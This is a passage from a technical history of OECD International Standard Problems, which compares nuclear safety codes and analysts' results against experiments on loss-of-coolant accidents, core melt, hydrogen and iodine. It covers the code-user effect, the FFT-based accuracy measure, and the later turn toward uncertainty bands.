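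Some of these are mistakes. An analyst who starts the accident before the calculated system has settled will mix the accident's effects with leftover drift, and the only remedy is to let the system settle first. Nodalization is a matter of judgment, because no textbook gives the correct number of volumes for a reactor vessel. *Effect of RELAP5/MOD3.2 user options on calculated results*, a study of a one-inch break in Westinghouse's AP600 reactor design, shows how much freedom a single analyst has. It describes three models of the same plant, any of which might appear in a competent safety analysis. The first had a quasi-three-dimensional vessel, the second simplified the downcomer, and the third kept a detailed downcomer but treated the core as one-dimensional.

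Users often choose the time step for practical reasons. Most codes adjust it automatically to save computing time, but a user can impose a smaller step to get past a point where the calculation fails. With some numerical methods, this changes the result significantly, and the user may not notice.

The 1998 report adds causes outside the analyst's control. Guidelines were incomplete, and error bands on the starting conditions were poorly defined. Analysts often lacked full information about a facility and filled the gaps with unqualified data. The compiler and the computer affected the results even with recent code versions, which is one reason participants should report exactly what they ran. For ISP-26, dePasquale reported running version 36.06 of RELAP5/MOD2 on a Cray X-MP.

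Two of the causes concern analysts' experience. As system codes became available to more people, some newcomers misread the results because they did not know the codes' limits. Experienced users compensated for known weaknesses by building their own engineering knowledge into the input deck, for instance through pressure-loss coefficients or multipliers on the break flow. Both causes increase the spread, but the second may well bring a calculation closer to reality.

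The 1995 study concluded that code users have a dominant effect on the predicted behaviour of the system. The exercises support a strong effect, but "dominant" is harder to establish. Comparing the influence of users with that of codes would require assigning several teams to each code, at random if possible. In an ISP, institutions choose their own codes, so a code that is easy to obtain may attract more beginners and look less accurate as a result. Smaller studies have the same difficulty. *Interaction of User and Models on System Code Predictions* describes six institutions that independently calculated one natural circulation test in the LOBI rig with five codes, so only one pair of calculations can have used the same code with different analysts.

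### Results before and after the teams saw the measurements

The open exercises show that not knowing the result explains at best part of the user effect. Every participant in ISP-26 had the measurements, and participants using the same code version still got significantly different results.

ISP-38, which concerned an accident during maintenance, is further evidence. Operators of a shut-down reactor sometimes lower the water to the middle of the main pipes so that workers can open the steam generators. Pumps remove the decay heat, and if they fail, the water starts to boil. The BETHSY test simulated such a failure with covers open on the pressurizer and a steam generator, at about 0.5% of full power and atmospheric pressure, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency.

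The codes were not originally developed for such conditions. At atmospheric pressure, steam takes up about 1,600 times as much room as the same mass of water, compared with about twenty times at 7 megapascals, so formulas fitted at high pressure are being used far outside their range. The 24 submissions followed the general course of the test, but the magnitudes they calculated differed considerably from the experiment and from each other, even among submissions made with the same code version. A team from Texas A&M University had similar results with RELAP5/MOD3.2. *Simulation of midloop operation of the BETHSY test facility* reports reasonable trends and timing but inaccurate predictions of specific phenomena.

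The participants also asked RELAP5's developers to fix numerical mass diffusion, in which a code spreads material through neighbouring volumes faster than it would really move. An analyst's choice of nodalization can reduce or worsen this diffusion but cannot remove it.

In the four exercises with both a blind and an open phase, the open results were generally better, or at least showed what had gone wrong. The improvement may have come from analysts finding real mistakes, adjusting their input decks until the curves fitted, or working from a better specification. The group may also have changed: ISP-27 had 28 blind contributions and 20 open ones, ISP-25 went from seven institutions to three, and ISP-22 went from seventeen submissions to four. If the teams that returned were more skilled or better funded, the average would have improved even if nobody had learned anything.

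ISP-33 is the clearest case of better information. The PACTEL rig was a model of a Soviet-designed VVER-440 at 1/305 by volume, with horizontal steam generators instead of the vertical ones used in Western plants. The experimenters removed water in steps and let the flow settle after each one. At first, the water circulated without boiling, as hot water rose from the core and cooler water sank from the steam generators. With less water, a mixture of water and steam circulated. Eventually the flow stagnated, and only steam rose to the steam generators, where it condensed. The teams predicted the overall course reasonably well without any earlier test to learn from. Their main errors were in when the flow stagnated and when the core began to heat up.

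During the test, a safety valve at the top of the vessel leaked whenever the pressure peaked, which the participants could not have known in advance. Their blind calculations had therefore simulated a slightly different experiment from the one that took place, so part of the error was not the analysts' fault. Their open calculations included the leak and generally improved for that reason, not because of tuning or a deeper understanding of reactor physics.

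In ISP-25, the improvement came mostly from better modelling of the nitrogen. The analysts may have learned from the blind phase, which had shown that the gas was the weak point, or they may have tried options until one worked. Tuning is clearer in ISP-22, where the codes reproduced the rate at which water recirculated on the secondary side of the steam generators only when analysts adjusted parameters. The resulting match is weak evidence of how a code would perform on another steam generator.

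One way to separate learning from tuning is to ask whether the analyst had a reason for the change that does not depend on the result, such as a misread drawing or a formula used outside its range. Another is to check quantities the analyst was not trying to match. If a new discharge factor improves the predicted pressure curve but worsens the prediction of how much water is left in the system, the improvement is probably an accident. The strongest test is to freeze the revised deck and use it to blindly predict a different experiment in the same rig. Karwat's summary for the NEA mentions no such test for any of the four. ISP-38 used the same rig as ISP-27, so participants in both could start with a good description of the facility. But ISP-38 was open and its conditions were very different, so its scatter cannot show whether the ISP-27 teams had learned anything useful about small breaks.

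A calculation that fails to match the experiment is more informative in the open phase, when analysts have seen the data, than in the blind phase, when the analyst may simply have made a mistake. In ISP-33, the behaviour of the loop seals remained a problem in the open phase. Analysts were free to adjust their input decks and still could not match the measurements, so the fault probably lies in the code or in how it divides the pipe.

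### Measuring the distance between two curves

Verdicts such as "reasonably well predicted" cannot settle whether an open calculation is better than a blind one. D'Auria and colleagues at the University of Pisa developed a numerical measure for this purpose, using the fast Fourier transform, a quick way of breaking a curve into waves of different frequencies. The analyst first samples the measured and calculated curves at the same points in time and subtracts one from the other:

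ΔF(t) = F_calc(t) − F_exp(t)

The transform turns this error curve into a set of amplitudes, one for each frequency f_n, and does the same for the measured curve. The average amplitude, AA, is the sum of the first set divided by the sum of the second:

AA = Σ |ΔF̃(f_n)| / Σ |F̃_exp(f_n)|

The tilde marks a transformed curve. A perfect calculation has an AA of 0, and a larger value means a larger error relative to the signal. A second number, the weighted frequency, shows whether the error is slow or fast:

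WF = Σ |ΔF̃(f_n)| · f_n / Σ |ΔF̃(f_n)|

A calculated pressure that is always 1 megapascal too high has the same AA as one that alternates between 1 megapascal too high and 1 megapascal too low, but the first has a WF of zero and the second a high WF. Analysts usually worry more about the steady offset, because it suggests something wrong with the model, whereas a rapid wobble often comes from noise or numerical effects.

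To score a whole calculation, the analyst takes a weighted average of AA over perhaps twenty quantities, giving more weight to those that matter more for safety or that the instruments measure more accurately. A calculation is usually considered acceptable if this average is below 0.4 and the AA for the pressure in the reactor's cooling system is below 0.1.

Analysts can use a single number to rank submissions or compare one team's blind and open results, but it can mislead. Suppose a rod is at 300 °C at seven of eight sampled times and 600 °C at the other, and a calculation shows 300 °C throughout, missing the only dangerous moment of the test. The error is a single spike of 300 °C, which gives an amplitude of 300 at each of the five frequencies, or 1,500 in total. The measured curve gives 2,700 at zero frequency and 300 at each of the other four, or 3,900 in total. AA is therefore 1,500/3,900,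 or 0.38. With the same temperatures in kelvin, AA is 0.25, because the measured values are higher and the denominator is therefore larger.

The result also depends on the period the analyst selects, since a long quiet stretch at the end of a test can dilute an early error. The transform treats each curve as if it repeated forever, so a pressure that starts at 15 megapascals and ends at 1 seems to jump back up at the end. This artificial jump adds to the amplitudes. Later versions of the method avoid it by attaching a mirror image of the curve to its end.

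The limit of 0.4 is a convention, not derived from any limit on cladding temperature. The 1998 report of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency calls the method "a valuable tool" and recommends first checking whether the calculation contains the same physical phenomena as the experiment. This order is right, because the missed heat-up in the example would fail that check. D'Auria co-wrote both the report and the paper it cites for the method, so the praise is not independent. AA also does not measure the spread between teams' results, since two teams can each have an AA of 0.3 and be wrong in opposite directions.

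### Remedies, and whether they worked

The first remedy was better codes. The developers of the newer generation, which had separate equations for steam and water, hoped that users would have fewer decisions to make. The agency's 1998 report acknowledges that in many ISPs the user effect had not fallen as drastically as expected. It still describes better physical models and numerical methods, including codes that refine the nodalization automatically, as the best long-term solution. This fits the finding from ISP-26, since a better drag model would reduce the consequences of every analyst's choices.

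The organisers of ISP-18 had called for detailed user guidelines, and the 1998 report still lists incomplete guidelines among the causes of the problem. It also recommends that developers tell users which nodalization to use for plant calculations. Developers can add to the confusion by changing the nodalization to suit one validation test without checking how the change affects others.

Another remedy is to restrict who does the work. A newcomer could get a system code running in a few days and build an unqualified input deck for a whole plant in a few weeks from the manuals alone. The 1998 report discourages this and recommends that experienced people run safety analyses and that an independent engineer check the input. Every figure in the deck should be traceable to a drawing or another source. Pre-processors, programs that help build the deck, can check elevations, wall areas and masses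 for consistency, but the organisations the committee consulted warned against depending on them.

The report sets out a longer procedure for using a code outside the range its developers have tested. The user first ranks the physical processes that control the accident, checks the individual formulas for those processes, compares the whole code with integral tests, and finally examines whether the result can be scaled up to a plant. This procedure would have been useful in ISP-38.

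The report ends with fifteen recommendations, most of them about management, including clear responsibilities, enough staff, competent reviewers and audits. A few are about the calculation itself, such as running sensitivity studies and having the code print a total balance of mass and energy so that the user can see whether it has wrongly added water. Eleven organisations in eight countries answered the questionnaire behind the report, so the recommendations reflect common practice in the field. Some of the management advice comes from European regulators' requirements for safety-critical software, which is a related but different problem.

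There is little evidence that these measures work. The 1998 report states that user training and programs for preparing input and processing output "have been found effective" in reducing the user effect, but it gives no figures. Its other conclusion, that "there is no substitution for user discipline", is a judgement rather than a finding. Karwat found in ISP-23 that more experienced teams predicted better, but this is only weak evidence for training.

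Shared inputs have been tested more fairly. In ISP-20, the participants started from the same input deck, and their results still differed where they had changed it. ISP-41, on radioactive iodine, was closer to an experiment. Nine teams calculated the same test first with their own inputs and then with an agreed set of rate constants. Three teams met the organisers' accuracy criteria with their own inputs, and four did with the agreed constants. The difference is small and could be due to chance.

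Training eventually became more formal. D'Auria (2007), in *The ‘Code-User Effect’ and the International Training Program*, describes a course that ended with an examination and certified participants who solved the assigned problems. The certificate shows that they could solve those problems, but not that the course reduces the user effect. To test that, organisers would have to give the same blind problem and code to analysts with and without the training, then compare both groups' predictions with the measurement.

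A remedy can reduce the spread between groups without improving accuracy, so comparing the groups only with each other would not be enough. Suppose five teams calculate peak temperatures between 800 and 1,000 °C for a test that reached 900 °C. After the developers issue strict guidelines, all five calculate between 790 and 810 °C. The user effect has almost disappeared, but every team now underestimates the peak by about 100 °C, and their agreement makes the error harder to suspect. Guidelines are most useful where someone has checked the recommended choices against experiments of the same kind as the case being analysed. Without such checks, some disagreement between competent teams is useful because it shows the regulator that the answer depends on a choice nobody has justified.

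## 1987–2012: exercises on core melt, hydrogen and radioactive release

In 1989 the participants in ISP-23 asked for exercises on severe accidents, in which the reactor core is damaged or melts. The committee had already started one, ISP-24, in October 1987. Karwat's summary for the NEA describes the first twelve such exercises, listed below. Five more had followed by 2012.

| Exercise | Ran | Experiment | Institutions (countries) | Format |
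|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISP-24 | Oct 1987–Dec 1989 | SURC-4: molten metal on concrete | 8 (7) | Blind, then open |
| ISP-28 | Apr 1990–Sept 1992 | PHEBUS B9+: damage to nuclear fuel rods | 15 (12) | Partly blind |
| ISP-29 | Apr 1990–June 1992 | HDR: hydrogen in a large containment | 10 (8) | Not stated |
| ISP-30 | Sept 1990–Apr 1992 | BETA V5.1: melt on concrete | 7 (5) | Open |
| ISP-31 | June 1991–June 1993 | CORA-13: bundle heated to melting | 9 (9) | Blind |
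| ISP-34 | Mar 1992–June 1994 | FALCON: transport of radioactive particles | 50 submissions (12) | One open part, one blind |
| ISP-35 | Jan 1993–Mar 1994 | NUPEC: gas mixing in a model containment | 12 (10) | Blind, then open |
| ISP-36 | Feb 1994–Feb 1996 | CORA-W2: bundle from a Russian design | 17 (9) | Blind |
| ISP-37 | May 1995–Dec 1996 | VANAM M3: particles in a model containment | 22 (12) | Open |
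| ISP-39 | Apr 1996–Sept 1997 | FARO L-14: molten fuel poured into water | 13 (10) | Open |
| ISP-40 | Mar 1997–July 1998 | STORM SR 11: particles in a pipe | 15 (10) | Blind, then open |
| ISP-41 | 1997–99 | RTF: iodine in irradiated water | 9 (8) | Not stated |

### Why the spread grows when the physics is poorly known

Above about 1,200 °C, the materials in a reactor core react with each other, melt, run down and freeze again. Each step changes the channels the steam flows through. Experiments are scarce because they are expensive and each one destroys its fuel bundle. Code developers have therefore often represented a whole process by one number, such as the temperature at which an oxidised cladding tube fails, and let the analyst choose it.

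Poorly known physics makes analysts' choices differ more and makes the results more sensitive to those choices. Competent analysts pick widely different values when there is little data to guide them, and some processes in a melting core amplify small differences. The reaction between zirconium cladding and steam is one of these:

Zr + 2 H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2 H₂ + heat

The oxide layer slows the reaction as it thickens. For a layer of a given thickness, the reaction rate is proportional to

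K(T) = A · exp(−B/T)

where T is the temperature in kelvin, and A and B are constants fitted to experiments. With B at about 17,000 K, a typical value, cladding at 1,550 K oxidises 44% faster than cladding at 1,500 K. The extra heat raises the temperature, which speeds up the reaction again, until the temperature shoots up by hundreds of degrees within minutes. Analysts call this the temperature escalation. Two calculations that differ by 50 degrees before the escalation can differ by a thousand while it is under way.

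Where the physics is poorly understood, it is also hard to tell a bad model from a user effect. Suppose two analysts run the same code, and one lets the oxidised cladding break at 2,300 K and the other at 2,500 K. In the first calculation, molten metal escapes earlier, runs down and blocks the lower part of the bundle. In the second, it stays inside the tube for longer and dissolves more of the fuel. By the committee's definition this difference is a user effect, since the code and the specification are the same. But the analysts only had to choose a temperature because the code can't calculate when the tube breaks, so the difference is equally due to the weak model. If no experiment has established the right value, nobody can say which analyst made the mistake.

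### Molten metal on concrete: ISP-24 and ISP-30

If a molten core gets through the reactor vessel, it falls onto the concrete floor. The concrete decomposes and melts, giving off steam and carbon dioxide. These gases bubble up through the melt and react with the hot metal to form hydrogen and carbon monoxide, both of which can burn.

The SURC-4 experiment in the United States reproduced this with 200 kilograms of stainless steel and 20 kilograms of zirconium in a crucible with a concrete floor. The experimenters heated the metal electrically for 162 minutes at 98 to 245 kilowatts. Eight institutions calculated the test blind. Their codes missed the trend of the melt temperature and the effect of the added zirconium, although some predicted the concrete erosion correctly. Users of the same code got considerably different results, which Karwat attributes to the options they chose.

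A simple heat balance suggests how a calculation can get the erosion right and the temperature wrong:

Q = h · A · (T_melt − T_c)

v = Q / (ρ · A · e)

Here Q is the power that flows into the concrete, A the contact area, T_c the temperature at which the concrete melts, v the speed of erosion, ρ the density of the concrete, and e the energy needed to heat and melt a kilogram of it. The coefficient h describes how easily heat crosses from the melt to the concrete, and analysts knew it poorly. It does not appear in the second equation. If one analyst chooses an h half as large as another's, both calculate the same erosion, but the first calculates a melt temperature twice as far above the concrete's melting point. In reality a hotter melt also loses more heat upwards, so the erosion would differ a little. The melt temperature also matters for safety because a hotter melt releases more radioactive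 material.

ISP-30 was an open exercise based on a similar experiment at Karlsruhe. The experiment went badly from the start, as the melt splashed against the crucible's cover and into the gas outlet and lost more than half its metal. The participants knew this but still overestimated the production of burnable gas. Their calculated melt temperatures differed significantly from the data and from one another, although they used versions of only two codes. They also underestimated the downward erosion, which in a power station determines when the melt gets through the foundation, and overestimated the sideways erosion.

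### Fuel bundles heated until they melt

Three exercises covered the earlier stage, when the fuel is still in the vessel. For two of them, the Karlsruhe research centre supplied experiments from its CORA rig, which electrically heated bundles of full-diameter rods. The heated rods had a tungsten core inside ring-shaped uranium dioxide pellets, so real fuel, cladding and absorber materials could react with each other.

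The CORA-13 test of November 1990 became ISP-31. According to *MELCOR 1.8.1 calculations of ISP31*, the bundle had 25 rods and reached more than 2,800 K. It was preheated with gas for 3,000 seconds, heated up for 1,870 seconds, and then flooded with water for 180 seconds. The damage started in the absorber rods, which in a reactor soak up neutrons to stop the chain reaction. Hagen, Hofmann and colleagues (1993), in *Results of SFD experiment CORA-13 (OECD International Standard Problem 31)*, report that the steel around these rods failed at about 1,200 °C, about 250 degrees below steel's melting range. The cause was probably a eutectic reaction, in which two solids in contact form a liquid below the melting point of either. The liquid then spread to the surrounding fuel rods.

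None of the codes used by the nine participating institutions could model how the absorber or spacer materials attacked the cladding. The participants predicted the heat-up quite well but were less accurate about when the escalation began. They overpredicted the hydrogen produced during the heat-up and generally could not predict the burst of hydrogen when the water came in. Their calculations of the final blockage were fairly good, but this is weak evidence for the models of melt movement because the codes left out the reaction that started the movement.

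The ISP-36 report, *CORA-W2 Experiment on Severe Fuel Damage for a Russian Type PWR* (Firnhaber, Yegorova and colleagues, 1996), compares 22 calculations code by code. The test bundle had the materials and hexagonal layout of the Soviet-designed VVER-1000 reactor, and its absorber rod contained boron carbide in stainless steel. The experimenters raised the electrical power steadily from 1.7 to 14.3 kilowatts over about 25 minutes, with steam flowing through the bundle for most of that time.

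Between 3,000 and 4,100 seconds, the measured fuel temperature rose from about 750 to 1,300 K, or half a degree per second. Most calculations stayed within a band of 100 to 150 K during this phase. The calculated start of the escalation was much more scattered, with a spread of 400 seconds. The heat-up error explains much of this spread, because at half a degree per second a calculation that is 100 K too cold reaches any given temperature 200 seconds late. The scatter therefore does not show that the oxidation formulas were wrong. The participants concluded that they needed a more accurate heat balance for the bundle, since several parts of it were uncertain, including the heat lost sideways through the insulation.

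A code that delayed the escalation could miss it entirely, because the power ramp ended at 4,500 seconds. At a height of 350 millimetres, an escalation occurred in the test but in only three of the 22 calculations. One of the three came from the Russian design bureau Gidropress, which used version 1.8.2 of the American code MELCOR and calculated that the cladding at that height melted completely. The British, Hungarian and other teams that used the same version calculated no escalation there.

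Firnhaber and colleagues plotted the range of results for each code and found no significant difference between the four main codes, because results from the same code varied too much. The users were not the only source of this variation, since the teams running the American code SCDAP/RELAP5, whose results varied most during the heat-up, used different versions of it.

The bundle gave off 68 grams of hydrogen. If all of it came from zirconium, about 1.5 kilograms of the metal had oxidised and released nearly 10 megajoules, compared with some 12 megajoules from the electric heaters during the power ramp. One calculation matched the total and four came close, but none matched the rate, which rose to 0.12 grams per second and stayed there for about five minutes. The rate affects how much hydrogen can collect in one part of the containment before it mixes with the air. The codes left out the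 oxidation of the boron carbide, and most left out that of the steel. Unless these sources were small, a calculation that matched the total without them overestimated the hydrogen from the zirconium.

Calculations of what happened to the boron carbide depended heavily on which models each code had. After the test, examiners found none left above about 500 millimetres. Among the few participants who calculated how much of it the steel had dissolved, two got at most 14%, while the others got 100% in the middle of the bundle. The users of SCDAP/RELAP5 submitted no result for this because their code had no suitable model. In MELCOR and the German code ATHLET-CD, the user set the temperature at which the absorber melted.

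One of the best sets of results in ISP-36 was not a blind prediction. Nobody had measured some of the boundary conditions, such as the temperature outside the insulation, so the German organisation GRS estimated them with ATHLET-CD while it had access to the measured bundle temperatures. The other participants received these estimates. GRS also submitted its own calculation, which matched the final distribution of absorber material almost perfectly, but this is not evidence of predictive skill because GRS had seen the measurements. The arrangement may also have favoured the other users of ATHLET-CD, because the estimates suited how that code handles heat losses. Firnhaber and colleagues state what GRS knew, so readers can discount its results.

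They sort the remaining uncertainties into four groups:

1. user effects, such as the nodalization, the time step and the choice of parameters;
2. misuse of existing models, for instance combining a formula for how fast molten zirconium dissolves fuel with a limit that does not belong to it;
3. a weak modelling basis, with many parameters to set;
4. processes that nobody understood well enough to model, and incomplete data.

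The third group makes the first so large, and the second is hard to distinguish from it, because when a code offers several rival formulas, users can easily combine them wrongly. An organiser cannot assign an error to one group from the submitted curves alone. That would require rerunning the calculation with one thing changed at a time.

ISP-45, based on the QUENCH-06 test at Karlsruhe, examined the hydrogen burst during flooding, which participants in ISP-31 had failed to predict. Operators who regain their pumps late in an accident would want to pour water on the core, and they need to know how much hydrogen that will release. The organisers published the blind results in *Comparison Report on the Blind Phase of the OECD International Standard Problem* (Hering, Homann and Lamy, 2002) and their interpretation separately in *Comparison and Interpretation Report of the OECD International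 Standard Problem No. 45* (Hering, Homann and colleagues, 2002). Separate publication keeps the predictions apart from later explanations of why they missed.

Molten fuel can also fall into water, and if it breaks into fine drops it boils the water very quickly and pressurises the vessel. ISP-39 examined this process using a FARO test at Ispra, in which 125 kilograms of molten uranium and zirconium oxide fell into a pool two metres deep. The participants had the test results, but the organisers still judged the scatter in their calculations "not yet acceptable". The calculated pressures were generally too low, an error on the unsafe side. Sensitivity studies showed that adjustable parameters strongly affected the answers, and the participants asked the code developers to explain the reasons for the options they offered.

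### Hydrogen and radioactive particles in the containment

Hydrogen is dangerous where it collects, so a containment code has to calculate its concentration in each part of the building. ISP-29 used the HDR building in Germany, which had also housed ISP-16 and ISP-23. The experimenters released a light mixture of helium and hydrogen more than twelve hours into a simulated small loss-of-coolant accident. Ten institutions calculated the temperatures and gas concentrations.

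The results for local hydrogen and steam scattered considerably, and the codes tended to underestimate stratification, in which warm or light gas stays in a layer at the top. This is partly because such codes treat each volume as perfectly mixed. If the upper half of a dome contains 12% hydrogen and the lower half none, a model with one volume for the dome gives 6% everywhere. A 6% mixture burns weakly, but a 12% mixture can burn fast enough to load the walls. The analyst can divide the dome into more volumes, but then has to guess how gas flows between volumes that have no wall between them. The participants asked for experiments on this flow. Karwat, who organised the exercise, again found that experienced teams did better.

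ISP-35, in a quarter-scale Japanese containment with 25 compartments, gave better results. Twelve institutions predicted the mixing of helium blind, and their predictions agreed qualitatively with the main measurements. However, the test included water sprays, which stirred the atmosphere efficiently. A code that assumes perfect mixing will do well when something mixes the gas, so ISP-35 does not overturn the finding of ISP-29. The spray also wetted the flow meters, which made it impossible to compare the local flows with the calculations. Later, ISP-47 studied the flow and layering of gases in three smaller vessels, TOSQAN and MISTRA in France and ThAI in Germany, and ISP-49 studied how hydrogen burns.

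ISP-37 had the widest scatter in results of the period. It concerned aerosols, the fine particles that carry much of the radioactivity released by a melting core. They float in the containment until they settle or stick to a wall, and any still floating can escape if the building leaks. The VANAM test released a hygroscopic (water-absorbing) aerosol into the model containment in Frankfurt. Although all 22 institutions had the measurements, their calculated concentrations differed by up to two orders of magnitude and were mostly too high.

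Such a large factor can come from a modest error. A particle's settling speed is proportional to the square of its diameter, and the concentration falls exponentially at a rate proportional to that speed:

C(t) = C₀ · exp(−v · t / H)

where v is the settling speed and H the height of the room. Suppose that in one calculation the concentration has fallen to 20% of its starting value. If the particles in another calculation are twice as wide at the same density, they settle four times as fast, and the concentration has fallen to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The two results differ by a factor of 125. Hygroscopic particles can easily double in width when the air is close to saturation, so an error of a few per cent in the humidity may be enough.

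Karwat likewise attributes most of the scatter to the codes' limited ability to calculate humidity, condensation and air flow. The experiment could not settle the matter because its humidity measurements were also very uncertain. The building also leaked at an unknown rate, which may account for part of the overestimate, because a calculation that ignores leakage does not remove the particles that escape. ISP-44 also dealt with aerosols, using the German KAEVER tests.

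### Faulty specifications

In some of the containment and aerosol exercises, the organisers supplied wrong or doubtful inputs. In ISP-40, the STORM rig at Ispra blew tin oxide particles through a straight pipe five metres long. In the first phase the particles stuck to the wall, and in the second a faster gas flow blew some of them off. The participants had to predict both phases blind. The organisers gave them the wrong steam flow for the first phase and discovered the error only before the second phase began.

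The error in the steam flow mattered because the exercise found that deposition depends strongly on the correct flow and temperature conditions. The submitted calculations tended to overpredict the deposits, and in the first phase either the codes or the incorrect steam flow might have been the cause. Karwat does not say how large the flow error was. Participants could use the correct flow in the open recalculations that followed, but a given test can be predicted blind only once.

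A faulty specification like this one is hard to notice from the results. In ISP-3, participants interpreted unclear starting conditions differently, so their answers spread apart. In ISP-40, everyone received the same wrong number, which shifted all the answers in the same direction without necessarily spreading them. The spread between the calculations could still be used as evidence about codes and users, but their distance from the measurement could not.

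ISP-28 had a milder version of the problem. It used a bundle of 21 nuclear fuel rods in the French PHEBUS reactor, surrounded by an insulating shroud of porous zirconia. The organisers specified the shroud's thermal conductivity but had underestimated how much it depended on pressure. Participants who followed the specification therefore calculated too little heat loss and overestimated the rod temperatures. Analysts who ignored the instruction could have come closer to the measurement. In ISP-34, on the transport of particles and vapours, the release rates given to the participants were uncertain. Karwat concludes that uncertainties in the experiment and the input data burdened the results in general.

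Experimenters can prevent this by checking their measurements before anyone calculates. In ISP-29 they found a calibration error in the steam supply and recalibrated the flow meter. The equivalent check in ISP-40 came one phase too late.

### ISP-41: repeating the calculations with agreed inputs

One way to separate the code from the user is to have every team calculate the same test twice, first with its own inputs and then with a common set. If the teams' choices are independent of the differences between their codes, the scatter follows roughly:

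s²(own inputs) ≈ s²(codes) + s²(inputs)

s²(agreed inputs) ≈ s²(codes)

where s is the standard deviation of the results. If calculated temperatures have a standard deviation of 50 °C in the first round and 40 °C in the second, the inputs contributed about 30 °C, because 50² − 40² = 30². The participants in ISP-3 had recommended a repeat of this kind in 1976. ISP-41 carried one out more than twenty years later.

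The exercise dealt with iodine, which is among the most harmful substances a damaged reactor can release. Iodine dissolves as iodide in the water at the bottom of the containment and stays there, but radiation turns part of it into forms that escape into the air. This happens much more easily when the water is acidic. The proposal for the exercise came from a workshop on iodine chemistry in Switzerland in June 1996, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. The experiment used a steel vessel in Canada that held 25 litres of water and 220 litres of gas next to a cobalt radiation source, and the experimenters changed the acidity in steps. To keep the experiment as simple as possible, they left out organic material, because iodine reacts with it to form volatile compounds that are harder to model.

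The organisers required a calculation to reproduce, throughout the test, the iodine in the gas within a factor of ten and the iodine in the water within 20%. Three of the nine teams met both criteria with their own inputs, and four did with the agreed rate constants.

The agreed constants covered only how iodine sticks to surfaces and comes off again, and how it passes between water and gas. The organisers ranked these processes second and third in importance. The most important was the set of chemical reactions that radiation causes in the water, and there the teams kept their own models and parameters. The repeat therefore shows that agreeing on the two less important inputs did little for accuracy, but not how much of the remaining error came from the codes and how much from the users' choices about the chemistry.

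A net gain of one team may also result from larger movements, such as three teams improving and two getting worse. A team could well get worse, because fitting a rate constant within one code partly corrects for that code's other simplifications, and a common value removes the correction. The count of successes measures accuracy, so it does not show whether the teams' results moved closer to each other. A better test would have used agreed inputs for all three processes and reported the spread before and after.

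Karwat's summary nevertheless concludes that all the codes could reproduce the experiment reasonably under the restricted conditions. Although five of nine calculations missed the criteria in the second round, this can be true if "could" means that a user who chose the right parameters would get the right answer. That is a modest claim, because a code with enough free constants can reproduce most simple experiments after the fact. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency adds that the codes' performance is "extremely reliant upon the judicious choice of user-defined kinetic parameters", and that for predictions those parameters must be valid over the whole range of conditions after an accident.

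The committee therefore added two more steps. In the first, which Ball, Glowa and colleagues describe in *International Standard Problem ISP-41 FU/1 Follow-up Exercise (Phase 1)*, the teams varied the conditions in their calculations to see where the codes disagreed. This compared the codes only with each other, so it could not show which were right. The second step, described in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *AECL International Standard Problem ISP-41 Follow-up exercise (Phase II)* (2004), again compared the codes with measurements, this time from more complex experiments in the Canadian vessel and in a second rig called CAIMAN.

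Organisers have also tried to agree the inputs in advance. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2010) describes a benchmark based on the accident at Three Mile Island. Nobody had recorded how much water the operators added and drained, so each team had to estimate it. To remove causes of disagreement unrelated to the codes, the organisers defined an alternative accident in a similar, fully specified plant. This accident was hypothetical, so there were no measurements of it.

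### ISP-46: the whole accident in one calculation

The exercises up to ISP-41 each covered one part of a severe accident, while ISP-46 covered most of one. It used FPT1, a July 1996 test in the French Phebus programme in which real fuel melted and its radioactive products travelled through a model cooling circuit into a model containment. According to the European Union's project page on CORDIS, the test was closer to a real situation than any earlier experiment. *First lessons from OECD/CSNI ISP-46* (Clément and Haste, 2003) describes the exercise as the first opportunity to assess the large severe accident codes as a whole.

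Clément, Haste and colleagues, in *Thematic network for a Phebus FPT1 international standard problem (THENPHEBISP)*, report that 33 organisations from 23 countries and international bodies took part. They submitted 47 base case calculations and a further 21 best-estimate calculations, made with fifteen codes. The quality of the results differed from one stage to the next:

| Stage | Calculated well | Calculated poorly |
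|---|---|---|
| Fuel bundle | Temperatures; hydrogen production | Final state of the core, unless the user chose a suitable melting-down temperature |
| Release from the fuel | Total of the volatile substances | Timing; less volatile substances; absorber metals and tin |
| Cooling circuit | Total amount retained | Where it settled; volatility of some elements |
| Containment | Pressure, temperature and the rate at which particles disappeared | Share of each process that removed them; iodine chemistry |

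In three of the four stages, the calculations predicted the totals more accurately than the individual parts. In the cooling circuit, they underestimated the deposits in the upper part of the reactor vessel and overestimated those in the steam generator, and the two errors largely cancelled. In a plant, the error in location could matter later in the accident, because deposits close to a hot core can evaporate again more easily than those further away.

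The calculated final state of the core depended on the temperature at which the user let the fuel collapse and flow down. Clément and colleagues warn that a value chosen to suit FPT1 is unlikely to fit every plant study, and recommend sensitivity calculations. The test was more than five years old when the exercise began in December 2001, so the good results for temperature and hydrogen do not show that the codes would have done as well in a blind prediction. This may also partly explain why the results look better than those of ISP-36.

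Iodine was the hardest part to predict. Its calculated behaviour in the containment depended on how much had left the fuel and how it had travelled through the circuit, so errors in those earlier stages carried over into the containment results. The two main difficulties were that some iodine was already a gas when it left the circuit, and that the codes had trouble predicting the organic iodine in the containment air. The first experiment in ISP-41 had avoided both because it had no circuit and no organic material.

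## 1994–2026: from single predictions to stated uncertainty

A calculated curve may run close to the measurement because the model is good or because of luck, and the curve alone cannot show which. Suppose a team calculates a peak cladding temperature of 1,050 K for a test that reached 1,077 K. Some of its inputs are uncertain, such as how well the fuel conducts heat. If reasonable changes to those inputs move the calculated peak by only 20 K, the 27 K miss suggests a fault in the code or the input deck. If they move it by 300 K, the team happened to choose values that gave a result close to the measurement, and an equally careful team could have missed by 200 K.

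Up to the 1990s, teams in the ISPs generally submitted one curve for each quantity, so the spread between teams was the main sign of uncertainty in the answers, though teams can agree closely because they share a mistake. An uncertainty band is an analyst's own estimate of the range in which the true value lies, with a stated probability. A regulator can compare the top of the band with the legal limit on cladding temperature, whereas a single best-estimate curve just below the limit does not show how likely the plant is to exceed it.

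The demand for uncertainty bands came from licensing. The United States first allowed realistic, or "best-estimate", LOCA calculations in 1988, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Post-BEMUSE Reflood Model Input Uncertainty Methods (PREMIUM) Benchmark* (2017). Applicants there can still use a deliberately pessimistic code, but those who use a best-estimate code must also estimate the uncertainty and show at least a 95% probability that the plant stays within the limits.

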